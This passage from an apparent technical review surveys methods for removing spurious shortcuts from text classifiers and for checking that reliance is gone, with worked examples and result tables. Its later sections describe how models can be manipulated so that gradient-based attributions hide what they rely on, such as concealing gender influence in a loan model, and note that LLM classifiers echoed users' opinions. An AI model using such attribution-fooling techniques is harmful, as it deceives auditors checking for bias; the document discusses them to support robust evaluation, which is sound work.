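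Even when a placeholder replaces every handle, the classifier can still tell tweets with a handle from tweets without one. Suppose that 30% of the training tweets mention @northrail and 80% of those are complaints, while another 10% mention friends' handles and 40% of those are complaints. Then 70% of the tweets with the placeholder are complaints, so the placeholder is also a spurious token, though a weaker one than @northrail. Deleting handles avoids this but can break sentences such as "thanks to @northrail I missed my exam". Numbers need more care, because using one placeholder for all of them makes "4/10" and "10/10" look the same and removes the reviewer's own verdict.

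Normalising handles to a placeholder may help less when a classifier is trained on film reviews and then applied to tweets. The reviews contain hardly any handles, so the placeholder rarely appears in training, and the classifier may respond to it as unpredictably as to an unknown handle. An ordinary first name could be a safer replacement, since average accuracy barely changed when Eshuijs and colleagues inserted random names into reviews.

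Another option is to hide a random share of the tokens each time a text comes up in training, so that the classifier can't rely on any one of them. In the two-cue model, where the opinion word is right 80% of the time and the spurious cue 90%, this doesn't change the optimal weights. The best prediction from whichever cues are visible still uses 1.39 and 2.20. Random masking can help when a cue predicts the label perfectly and plain training would stop before learning much else, because the classifier has to learn from other words in the texts where that cue is hidden.

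Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, spread the classifier's attention more evenly instead. They suspect that a classifier overreacts to a word when the word's vector draws on too little context. In each layer of BERT, the new vector for token i mixes information from all positions j with weights aᵢⱼ, and the entropy of those weights measures how wide the mix is:

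Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

EAR computes the entropy of each token's attention weights, averages it over the tokens in each layer, adds up the layer averages, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the classification loss. In a ten-token text, a token's entropy is 0 if one position gets all the weight and 2.30 if every position gets the same weight.

The method averages the attention weights over the heads and then applies a softmax, a function that turns any numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The weights are already such shares, so the softmax flattens them and weakens the training signal. Even with all the attention on one of ten tokens, the entropy is 2.23, and training can raise it only to 2.30.

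EAR was tested on three hate-speech collections. The table compares it with plain fine-tuning and with the SOC penalty of Kennedy and colleagues, which needs a list of identity terms. The AUC column gives the average over the terms, measured on template sentences, half of which are hateful. All figures are in percent.

| Collection | Training | AUC, template sentences | F1 for hate, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
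| Misogyny, English | Plain BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| | SOC penalty | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| | SOC penalty, terms missing from list | 68.6 | 43.7 |
| | EAR | 80.1 | 70.8 |
| Misogyny, Italian | Plain BERT | 47.3 | 83.6 |
| | SOC penalty, translated list | 45.5 | 81.7 |
| | EAR | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Hateful tweets, English | Plain BERT | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| | SOC penalty | 56.2 | 86.2 |
| | EAR | 74.3 | 91.9 |

Only the first collection gives clear support for EAR. EAR reduced the bias there without lowering F1, while the SOC penalty with an incomplete list did worse than no penalty. In Italian, every classifier in the table ranked the template sentences slightly worse than chance. In the third collection, 88% of the test tweets are hateful, so a program that labelled every tweet as hateful would get an F1 of about 94, higher than EAR's.

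### With edited copies

A more direct remedy, for a developer who can edit texts, is to add counterfactual edits to the training data. One kind of edit changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. The other keeps the spurious feature but reverses the opinion and the label, as in a copy of the railway tweet with "hated" instead of "loved".

In the first kind, the copies have to break the link between @northrail and complaints, by removing the handle from tweets that have it and adding it to tweets that don't. Replacing @northrail with @southrail would only teach the classifier that both handles go with complaints.

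In the two-cue model, both kinds of edit have the same effect. If every text gets a copy, the spurious cue is right half of the time, its weight drops to 0, and the opinion word keeps its weight of 1.39. Far fewer copies are enough to change the predicted labels. If a random seventh of the texts get copies, the spurious cue is right 80% of the time, as often as the opinion word. With any more copies, the opinion word determines the predicted label when the two cues disagree.

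A program can reverse the opinion in a text only if it can identify the words that express it. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) starts with the words that a linear classifier weights heavily. For a text containing such a word, the method searches texts with the opposite label for a different heavily weighted word in nearly the same context, using BERT vectors to compare contexts. For example, "I loved the ride" and "I hated the ride" differ only in their verbs, so "loved" is probably a genuine cue. Words with very high match scores were very likely to be genuine according to a human's annotations, but such close matches are presumably rare in long reviews.

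Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *CURE* that editing listed words requires knowing the words in advance and cannot remove shortcuts that are topics. Their example is a classifier that has learned to associate food with positive sentiment, so it labels complaints about soggy breading and dry meat as positive. Replacing one dish with another wouldn't help. They also consider it too expensive to have a large language model write counterfactual texts, although a line of code is enough when the shortcut is a handle.

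Kocak and colleagues train a small network to remove the topic from each text's vector. They use a second network to check that the original vector can still be rebuilt from the result. These aims conflict, because a vector that allows perfect reconstruction still contains the topic. They report F1 gains of about 10 points on IMDb and 2 on Yelp. The method relies on GPT-4o to label the texts by topic, although they call it independent of prior knowledge.

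### With several domains

Texts from several domains can reveal a spurious cue that nobody has named, because the cue's link to the label may vary between domains. Suppose there are two source domains of equal size. The spurious cue is right 95% of the time in the first and 85% in the second, and the opinion word is right 80% of the time in both. Pooling the domains gives the earlier two-cue model, so plain training again gives the spurious cue a weight of 2.20, and the classifier follows that cue whenever the two disagree.

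Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a classifier that is the best choice in every domain at once. The usual version multiplies the logits by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of each domain's average loss Rₑ with respect to w:

loss = Σₑ [Rₑ + λ × (dRₑ/dw)²], with the slope taken at w = 1

A nonzero slope means that making the classifier either more or less confident would lower the domain's loss. For the plain classifier, the slope is −0.064 in the first domain, where the spurious cue is more reliable, and +0.064 in the second. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 0.81 to the plain classifier's total loss of 0.50, which brings it to 1.31. A classifier that uses only the opinion word has a total loss of 1.00 and no penalty, so it now scores better than the plain classifier.

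IRM can fail in several ways. If the spurious cue is equally reliable in all the source domains, both slopes are zero and IRM does the same as plain training. If a genuine word's link to the label varies between domains, as it does for "cold" between drinks and hotel rooms, IRM penalises reliance on that word too. A large network can also classify nearly all its training texts correctly with high confidence, which makes every slope tiny whatever the network relies on. λ is also hard to set. Harkare and colleagues lowered it from 10,000 to 100 after their first settings failed.

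Distributionally robust optimisation over groups (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

loss = max over groups g of R_g

The result of group DRO depends on how the groups are defined. If they are the two domains, the second always has the higher loss, so the method trains for that domain alone. The spurious cue's weight then falls only to 1.73, still above the opinion word's 1.39. If the groups instead combine the label with the spurious cue, texts in which the cue misleads form their own groups. The weight then falls to 0 and worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, but this requires someone to mark the spurious cue in every training text. Harkare and colleagues used domains as groups. They also note that large networks need strong regularisation for group DRO to work, presumably because otherwise the training loss approaches zero in every group and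 no worst group remains.

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) adds a second classifier that predicts a text's domain from its vector, and trains the language model to make this prediction as hard as possible. Vectors without traces of the domain can still contain spurious cues. In the example, the spurious cue points to positive in half of the texts in each domain, so on its own it doesn't help predict the domain, and DANN puts little pressure on the model to remove it. DANN may instead remove genuine cues that occur mainly in one domain, such as the word "delicious".

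Harkare and colleagues left all tweets out of the training, so DANN could only make film, product and hotel reviews resemble each other. Its poor result on tweets therefore cannot be due to the reason they give, which is that a domain classifier can easily tell tweets from long reviews. Developers who have unlabelled tweets can show them to the domain classifier, but Harkare and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

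Fish favours updates that help all domains at once. A copy of the model takes a small step on each domain in turn, and the original then moves part of the way towards the copy. Over many rounds, this makes the domains' gradients more likely to point in the same direction. Its weakness is that domains can agree on a spurious cue. In the example, the gradients from both domains increase the cue's weight until it reaches 1.73, when the second domain's gradient starts to reduce it. By then, the cue already outweighs the opinion word. Fish protects much better against a cue that points to opposite labels in different domains.

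When tweets are the target, the training texts contain hardly any handles. This may be why IRM, group DRO and Fish scored similarly on tweets, and no better than AGM.

### Which shortcuts IRM rejects

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They distinguish three mechanisms, all of which could occur in the railway tweets:

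- **Label-generated feature:** unhappy customers tag the company, so the opinion causes the handle.
- **Confounding:** commuters are more irritable than tourists and also more likely to know the handle, so a third factor causes both.
- **Selection bias:** the archive has kept the complaints with the handle but lost most of the praise with it.

They created each kind of shortcut in book reviews labelled by helpfulness, news articles labelled by topic, and film plots labelled by genre. The shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, for example matching the label 90% of the time rather than 70%, and its correlation with the label was reversed in the test texts. Both plain training and IRM updated only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each cell gives test accuracy with plain training, then with IRM.

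| Mechanism | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did better in all nine cases, but it lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points where the shortcut still held. The mechanism mattered less than the contrast between the environments, and the gains tended to grow as the contrast widened.

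The design favours IRM, however. A complete reversal is the harshest possible test of plain training, and the researchers used their knowledge of the shortcut to build environments that differed in the right respect. A developer with the same knowledge could simply rebalance the data. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results with naturally occurring domains were mixed. IRM showed no consistent advantage over plain training in one large benchmark, and it helped little on MNLI's sentence pairs when the environments were genres of text.

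Results were less uniform in the more realistic tests. One used biographies in which gender was a strong clue to profession, with the link again reversed in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. Another test added Morgan Freeman's name to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Since the language model stayed frozen, the experiments don't show whether a fully fine-tuned one would learn to satisfy the penalty while still relying on the misleading clues.

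### With groups based on a suspected feature

If a program can detect the suspected feature, developers can form groups without manual annotation. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses such groups to retrain only the last layer. It assumes that plain fine-tuning leaves the genuine information in the text vectors even when the last layer uses it poorly, as Chew and colleagues found for the planted words "book" and "movie".

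Suppose that 10,000 railway tweets consist of 2,400 negative and 600 positive tweets with the handle, and 2,600 negative and 4,400 positive tweets without it. The developer fine-tunes the language model on all of them, freezes it, draws 600 tweets from each of the four groups, and fits a new last layer by logistic regression. In this balanced sample, the handle does not predict the label. The sample has only 2,400 tweets, which is acceptable for fitting one layer, but it would be too small if the smallest group had only a handful of tweets.

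A product of experts (PoE) uses all the texts. The developer first trains a simple bias model that sees only the suspected features, then trains the real classifier on the combined prediction. With two labels, combining means adding the logits:

z = z_bias + z_main

After training, only z_main is used for prediction. In the two-cue model, the best combined prediction is still 1.39g + 2.20s. The bias model already supplies 2.20s, so the main classifier has to learn only 1.39g. This can backfire when a suspected feature is partly genuine, such as a negation or a group name in an attack on that group. The bias model then captures some of the genuine evidence, and the main classifier never learns it.

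*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) measures how much one training text influences the model's prediction for another. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two texts' losses with respect to the model's parameters, so it is close to 1 if training on either text would change the parameters in nearly the same direction.

In a demonstration, BERT had to distinguish short texts from long ones. A token A accompanied 90% of the short texts and a token B 90% of the long ones. For a typical long text with B, other long texts with B were more influential than long texts with A, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The token shouldn't matter, so the difference is a sign of reliance. Influence tuning alternates ordinary training steps with steps that reduce the square of this difference:

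J = (average influence of texts with the same token − average influence of texts with the other token)²

All the texts in the comparison have the same label. Differentiating J involves second derivatives, as gradient penalties do. If the influence score uses only the last layer's weights for that label, it reduces to the cosine similarity of the two text vectors. The method then makes complaints with the handle as similar to complaints without it as they are to each other. Han and Tsvetkov report that influence tuning clearly outperformed adversarial training in controlled tests on two datasets. Like DFR, influence tuning needs each text to be marked for the suspected feature, but that feature may be something no single token expresses, such as length.

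### With groups based on mistakes

Some methods infer groups from the classifier's own errors. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) combines this idea with a search for causal features. Its method, CCR, first fine-tunes the classifier with an added loss term that makes the features (the numbers in the last layer's vector) as independent of each other as possible. It then retrains only the last layer, with two changes to the loss.

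The first change reweights the texts. Within each class, CCR separates the texts that the first classifier got right from those it got wrong and weights each group in inverse proportion to its share. In the two-cue model, plain training errs on exactly the 10% of texts where the spurious cue points to the wrong class. After reweighting, the spurious cue is right half of the time, so the classifier's weight on it drops to 0.

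Reweighting based on errors fails just as completely if the opinion word is the stronger cue. When that word is right 95% of the time, the errors are the 5% of texts where it misleads. Reweighting makes the opinion word look useless, so the retrained layer follows the spurious cue and target accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. Real errors have many causes, so the harm would usually be milder, but anyone using errors as a guide should first check that they involve a spurious cue.

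The second change rewards features that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct label. CCR sets one feature at a time to zero and compares the outputs. A standard lower bound for a feature's score is

p(correct label with the feature) − p(correct label without it)

Zhou and Zhu's printed formula subtracts the probability of a wrong label without the feature. This is probably a misprint, because it would reward features that make no difference. More seriously, the comparison measures what the classifier uses, not what the label depends on, so a spurious feature with a large weight would score well. AGM treats a strong effect on the output as a sign that a token is spurious, whereas CCR treats it as a sign that a feature is genuine. Neither assumption is safe without outside evidence. Zhou and Zhu report that CCR beat plain fine-tuning and two simpler reweighting methods on most of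 the four datasets tested, two of which had planted shortcuts.

### DFR and PoE compared

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these remedies on the same data, using the patterns that UNMASK had found to define the groups. On CivilComments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments mentioning each of eight identities, which gives 16 groups, and reported the lowest of the 16 figures. This worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

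| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Full fine-tuning on the balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| PoE | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erasing the patterns' directions from the vectors | 65.4% | 64.6% |

DFR was best for both models, and it lowered BERT's overall accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. It also did slightly better than the 70.1% an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups. RoBERTa started out lower than BERT, so better pre-training had not weakened the link between identity and toxicity.

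But the ranking depends on how the groups are defined. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the BERT experiment with groups based on the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels, all of them insults. DFR then reached only 64.8%, with large differences between runs, and PoE reached 69.3%. UNMASK's patterns, which include the names of ethnic and religious groups, made PoE more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic comments about each of the eight identities. This would be expected if the bias model had kept the classifier from learning evidence it needs.

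On natural language inference, the task of judging how two sentences relate, the order was reversed. On HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, plain BERT scored 52.4%, close to guessing. PoE with reweighted groups scored 65.0%, and ordinary PoE scored slightly lower. DFR did no better than plain fine-tuning and lowered BERT's score on ordinary MNLI pairs by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the patterns involved are spread over three labels and depend on syntax, so a new last layer on frozen vectors can't correct for them. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the score for PoE with reweighted groups had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs.

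CivilComments seems the closer comparison for a handle, since the suspected feature there also depends on which words occur. A developer can fit both remedies in an afternoon and compare them on texts where the handle points to the wrong label.

### Corrections after training

A finished classifier can also be corrected without retraining, as Eshuijs and colleagues did by switching off attention heads. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, instead remove part of what fine-tuning changed. They subtract each weight matrix of the original model from its fine-tuned version, split the difference into simple components ordered by size (a singular value decomposition), and add back only the k largest:

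W = W_original + Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with i running from 1 to k

Sun and Troitskii tested this on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification tasks. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the components reduced the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They describe the reduction as up to fivefold, but 68% is about threefold. Keeping random components, or only the smallest ones, worked less well on CivilComments.

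The researchers propose that fine-tuning stores the task in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that a partial return to the original model would also explain them. In one test, they planted a marker that identified every negative film review. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% on balanced data, and its accuracy rose towards the original model's 87% as they removed more of the update. Apparently, a strong shortcut can occupy the large components too. Although the method needs no group labels, the researchers chose the best k for each task using validation texts sorted into groups, so a developer without such texts would have to guess k.

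In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) change the model's input without changing the model. For each text, they create one version for every value of the shortcut, such as one with the handle and one without, and average the model's predictions.

In the two-cue model, when the opinion word is positive, the classifier gives a probability of 0.97 if the spurious cue agrees and 0.31 if it doesn't. The plain average is 0.64, whichever version the user wrote. That gives the label the opinion word supports, but the correct probability given that word is higher, at 0.80. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a plain average ranks texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. Getting correct probabilities requires weighting each version's prediction by how often its shortcut value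 occurs with the rest of the text. Here the weights are 0.74 and 0.26, which give 0.80. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each version.

The experiments used six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model classified solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion. In the second, it classified people as attorneys or paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. The shortcut was misleading in about 95% of the relevant test cases. The table gives the AUC averaged over the models, where 0.5 is guessing. The fine-tuned models were trained only to predict the label, on data in which the shortcut was usually right.

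| Model and method | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned, plain average over edits | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data instead | 0.791 | 0.945 |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Not fine-tuned, plain average over edits | 0.609 | 0.792 |

Large language models used as classifiers have the same fault as BERT, and the maths task shows that they can have it without fine-tuning. An AUC of 0.113 on that task means the models mostly repeated the user's opinion. On the occupation task, the models without fine-tuning relied much less on gender, so averaging had little to correct. Averaging also cannot give a model an ability it lacks, which may be why the maths scores stayed modest.

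Truncating the update requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but the user doesn't have to identify the shortcut. Averaging works on a model behind a paid API if the API returns probabilities, but the user has to know the shortcut and be able to edit it. Matton and colleagues used another language model to change the gender in biographies, but for a handle in a tweet, a line of code and one extra query are enough.

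## Checking that the reliance is gone

A classifier trained to lower a token's attribution score can still rely on that token after the score drops. Scores of the kind used in training, such as those in AGM's heatmaps, are therefore weak evidence that the reliance is gone.

### Training towards human rationales

Ferreira and colleagues looked for this problem in sentiment classifiers. They trained the classifiers to give high scores to the tokens in a rationale (the words a human marks as the reason for a label) and low scores to the rest, instead of penalising unwanted tokens. They used 6,920 film-review sentences from SST-2 and a version of RoBERTa adapted to long texts, and repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds.

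They first used a joint loss. It has the same form as the loss with an attribution penalty, but the added term is an explanation loss, which is the average difference between the token scores and the rationale. In a second set of experiments, they minimised the classification loss while holding the explanation loss close to the lowest value that training could reach, even if this reduced accuracy.

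They trained three scores this way: attention in the top layer, attention rollout over all layers, and Gradient×Input. They then scored the trained classifiers with DecompX, which they had not used in training. DecompX splits each vector in the model into parts from each input token and follows those parts through every layer.

Agreement in the table is the probability, in percent, that a random rationale token scores higher than a random non-rationale token, so 50 is chance. The version of DecompX used here includes the classification head, the final part of the model, which produces the label. Movies is a set of 399 long film reviews.

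| Training | Agreement of the trained score | Agreement of DecompX | F1, SST-2 | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Joint loss, attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Joint loss, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Joint loss, Gradient×Input | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Constraint, attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
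| Constraint, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Constraint, Gradient×Input | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Training with the joint loss more than doubled attention's agreement but left DecompX's agreement unchanged. Someone who checked only attention would conclude that the classifier had learned to base its decisions on the words people consider relevant. DecompX can detect such a change, because its agreement rose to 76.9 when the researchers constrained rollout.

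In the published version of their paper, Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the connection between this kind of training and reliance on rationale tokens "has been overstated". They consider whole-model scores such as rollout and Gradient×Input much harder to cheat than attention in one layer. The results for rollout support this better than those for Gradient×Input. Constraining Gradient×Input raised its own agreement by 31 points but that of DecompX by only 3. It also did by far the most damage to performance. F1 on Movies fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15.1 across seeds, whereas constraining rollout lowered it by only 1.5 points.

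### Single-layer and whole-model scores

An attention score from a single layer can miss a token's influence. Suppose a model has two layers. In the first layer, the position of "ride" puts 80% of its attention on the handle @northrail and 20% on itself. In the second layer, the position used for the prediction attends only to "ride". The handle's attention score in the second layer is 0, although "ride" now carries information about the handle.

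Rollout treats each position's vector as half its own previous content and half content from attention. After the first layer, the handle accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the vector at "ride". The predicting position takes half of its content from "ride", so the handle's rollout score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

A loss on top-layer attention does not account for how the earlier layers mixed the tokens, so training can satisfy it mostly by adjusting attention near the top. A loss on rollout includes the attention weights of every layer. Consistent with this, Ferreira and colleagues found that training on attention changed agreement only in the top layer, while constraining rollout changed it throughout the model.

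The paper describes the classifier as hiding its use of other tokens in the lower layers, but a simpler explanation is that those layers kept working much as before. Scores from the other attribution methods fit this explanation, since they were about as similar between the plain and attention-trained classifiers as between two plain classifiers with different seeds.

### Why scores on other domains still rose

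Under the joint loss, training on attention raised average F1 on all four large collections from outside SST-2, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Greater reliance on rationale tokens probably did not cause these gains, since the independent methods found little or no increase in it. Avoiding a few poor runs is enough to raise an average, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that fewer runs went badly. On Movies, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Even the 2.1-point gain on Movies is uncertain, because a Welch's t-test on the published figures gives a t of about 1.6, below the 2.1 needed for significance at the 5% level.

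In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the steadier training. They trained the attention of BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, towards either human rationales or randomly chosen tokens. The random tokens often helped about as much as the rationales. The researchers suspect that both add noise that keeps the classifier from fitting its training data too closely.

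A gain on new text can come from the extra loss term even if the choice of tokens contributes nothing. One experiment tested this by shuffling the labels, so that the models could only memorize individual examples. Plain BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, but the models with trained attention did not, whichever tokens they used.

### What carries over to penalties on spurious tokens

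The mismatch between scores applies directly to attribution penalties. AGM's score is also local, since it comes from the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues did not test it, so it is unknown how easily training can lower the score without removing the reliance.

Penalizing a handle should reduce accuracy much less than training towards rationales does. Training towards rationales restricts every token in a text, including useful ones that the annotator didn't mark. A penalty on a handle restricts only one token, so the classifier can still use all the others. Accuracy could still drop substantially if that token is a necessary word such as "not".

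Their study covers one task and one pre-trained model, and few datasets include the human rationales needed for this kind of study. The study shows that training on a score can improve it without a matching change in what the classifier relies on, but it doesn't show how often this happens with penalties on spurious tokens.

### Misleading gradients

Other researchers have produced misleading scores on purpose. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image classifiers with a loss that closely resembles AGM's. Their loss adds a penalty on the pixels with the highest attribution scores to the classification loss. The main differences from AGM are that they fixed the set of pixels in advance, using the original classifier, and penalised absolute scores instead of squares. They also wanted to change only the scores, whereas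 AGM is meant to change what the classifier relies on.

It worked on three large networks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, while the scores moved away from the pixels that had ranked highest. The researchers then deleted pixels a few at a time to find out what one of the manipulated networks was using. Deleting pixels in the order of the original scores harmed its predictions about as much as it harmed the original network's. Deleting them in the order of the new scores did less harm than deleting them at random. The network was evidently still using the same parts of the image.

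Wang, Tuyls and colleagues obtained a similar result with text in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). (Junlin Wang is not one of the Wangs who studied lists of spurious words.) They combined a BERT classifier with a small second network and added up the two outputs:

combined output = classifier's output + second network's output

They trained the second network to give every label the same probability, so that it barely affected predictions, but to have very large gradients on stop words such as "the" and "of". A function can have a steep slope even if its value barely changes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to an output moves it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10.

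The combined sentiment classifier made the same prediction as the original on 99% of texts. The share of texts in which a stop word had the largest Gradient×Input score by magnitude rose from 14% to 97%, but the share stayed at 10% with integrated gradients. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons from physicians by their biographies, the same trick reduced the average score of gender pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006. Their average score with integrated gradients was 0.021 before and 0.023 after, so the bias was still visible with that method.

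Integrated gradients can be misled too. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, the method ranked a stop word first in 47% of texts. However, they report that manipulating gradients directly, without a second network, noticeably reduced accuracy in their early trials with text. Misleading gradients may therefore be less likely to arise by accident than these deliberate attacks suggest.

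Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain why such manipulation is possible in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and training on them does not determine how the output changes in directions in which real inputs never vary. They prove that, under this assumption, one classifier can match another on all the data and still have almost any chosen gradient scores.

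Their example is a bank that decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on gender, coded +1 for men and −1 for women, and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, tax, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds this term to the total:

1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is zero for every applicant, so it changes no decisions. But income now has a weight of 400.1 and tax a weight of −1000. For an applicant with a scaled income of 1, Gradient×Input gives 400.1 for income, −400 for tax and at most 0.9 for gender. Gender looks negligible, but changing it from female to male still raises the total by 1.8. If "40" and "minute" always occurred together, they could hide a handle's influence in the same way.

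To fix this, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data varies. In the loan example, this removes the two huge scores and makes gender dominant again. It is less clear how to do this for text, where real inputs differ by whole tokens and there are no inputs in between.

Heo and colleagues had suggested another defence, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. It was harder to fool in their trial, where fooling it lowered accuracy by about 10%. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) casts doubt on that defence. It describes image classifiers that were trained to have arbitrary input gradients and were as accurate as normally trained ones, but their SmoothGrad scores were also unusable. The paper's own attribution method remained relatively stable, but the experiment used images, so it doesn't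 directly show that the method would be stable on text.

### Test 1: edit the suspect token

The remaining tests should follow in the order given here, starting with the direct check that takes the least effort. All the pass and failure figures are invented.

The first test works like the paired edits in UNMASK. It changes only the suspect token in target texts, in a way that preserves the correct label, and compares the predictions before and after. If the token is the handle @northrail, the test should include a friend's handle as a replacement as well as @southrail, since the classifier may treat all railway companies alike.

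It helps to record how many labels change, the average change in the logit, and the average absolute change. The average change shows whether the handle consistently pushes tweets towards one label. The average absolute change also detects a handle that pushes some tweets one way and some the other, as an unfamiliar handle might. Probabilities can hide an effect when the classifier is confident, since a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982.

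Swapping a token is usually safer than deleting it, because the result is still an ordinary tweet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of attribution methods, describes an attack in which someone trains a model to make discriminatory predictions on real inputs but not on the unnatural ones that LIME and some versions of SHAP create.

Suppose replacing @northrail in 1,000 tweets changes 180 of the plain classifier's labels. A penalised classifier passes the check if only 15 of its labels change, about as many as when an unimportant word in the same tweets is replaced. It fails if 150 still change, even if the handle's Gradient×Input score has dropped by 95%.

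Passing this test is evidence only about the edited token. The classifier may now rely on "40" or "minute" instead, so the developer should repeat the test with other tokens linked to the label.

### Test 2: plant a token and reverse it

The second test plants a shortcut, as Bastings and colleagues did to test attribution methods, but then makes it point to the wrong label. Herrewijnen and colleagues did this with punctuation. They altered up to 75% of 500 IMDb reviews, ending every sentence in the altered positive reviews with an exclamation mark and every sentence in the altered negative ones with a question mark. They then tested the classifiers on reviews with the same shortcut, reviews with the shortcut reversed, and unaltered reviews.

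The table gives the average F1 over three seeds when 75% of the training reviews contained the cue. It includes one version of the attention loss per model.

| Model | Attention trained towards | Same cue | Reversed cue | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Nothing (plain) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa | Nothing (plain) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
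| DeBERTa | Human rationales | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Training towards rationales raised BERT's score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but the test with the reversed cue shows that the classifier still followed the punctuation almost every time it was present. DeBERTa improved more, though its score of 0.37 on that test is still worse than guessing. Human rationales can reduce sensitivity to spurious cues, as Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude, but the reduction falls far short of removing the reliance.

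To test an attribution penalty, a developer can insert a meaningless token into 90% of the negative training texts and 10% of the positive ones, then train one classifier with the penalty and one without. The developer then tests both on three sets of texts: one where the token mostly appears in negative texts, as in training, one without the token, and one where it mostly appears in positive texts. The classifier trained without the penalty should do badly on the third set. If it doesn't, the shortcut is too weak to test the penalty. The penalised classifier passes if its F1 scores are similar across the three sets, such as 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, and fails if its score drops sharply on the third, as in 0.99, 0.90 and 0.20.

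In a harder version, the developer plants two tokens that always occur together and lists only one of them for the penalty. If reversing both causes a large drop but reversing the listed one alone doesn't, the classifier now relies on the other instead. AGM doesn't use a list, so the developer plants the token and lets the method find it.

### Test 3: use a different attribution method

The third test scores the classifier with an attribution method that was not used in training, preferably one that works differently. If training penalized gradients, occlusion or LIME would be suitable. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods, as varied as possible, because they know of no single manipulation that works against all of them.

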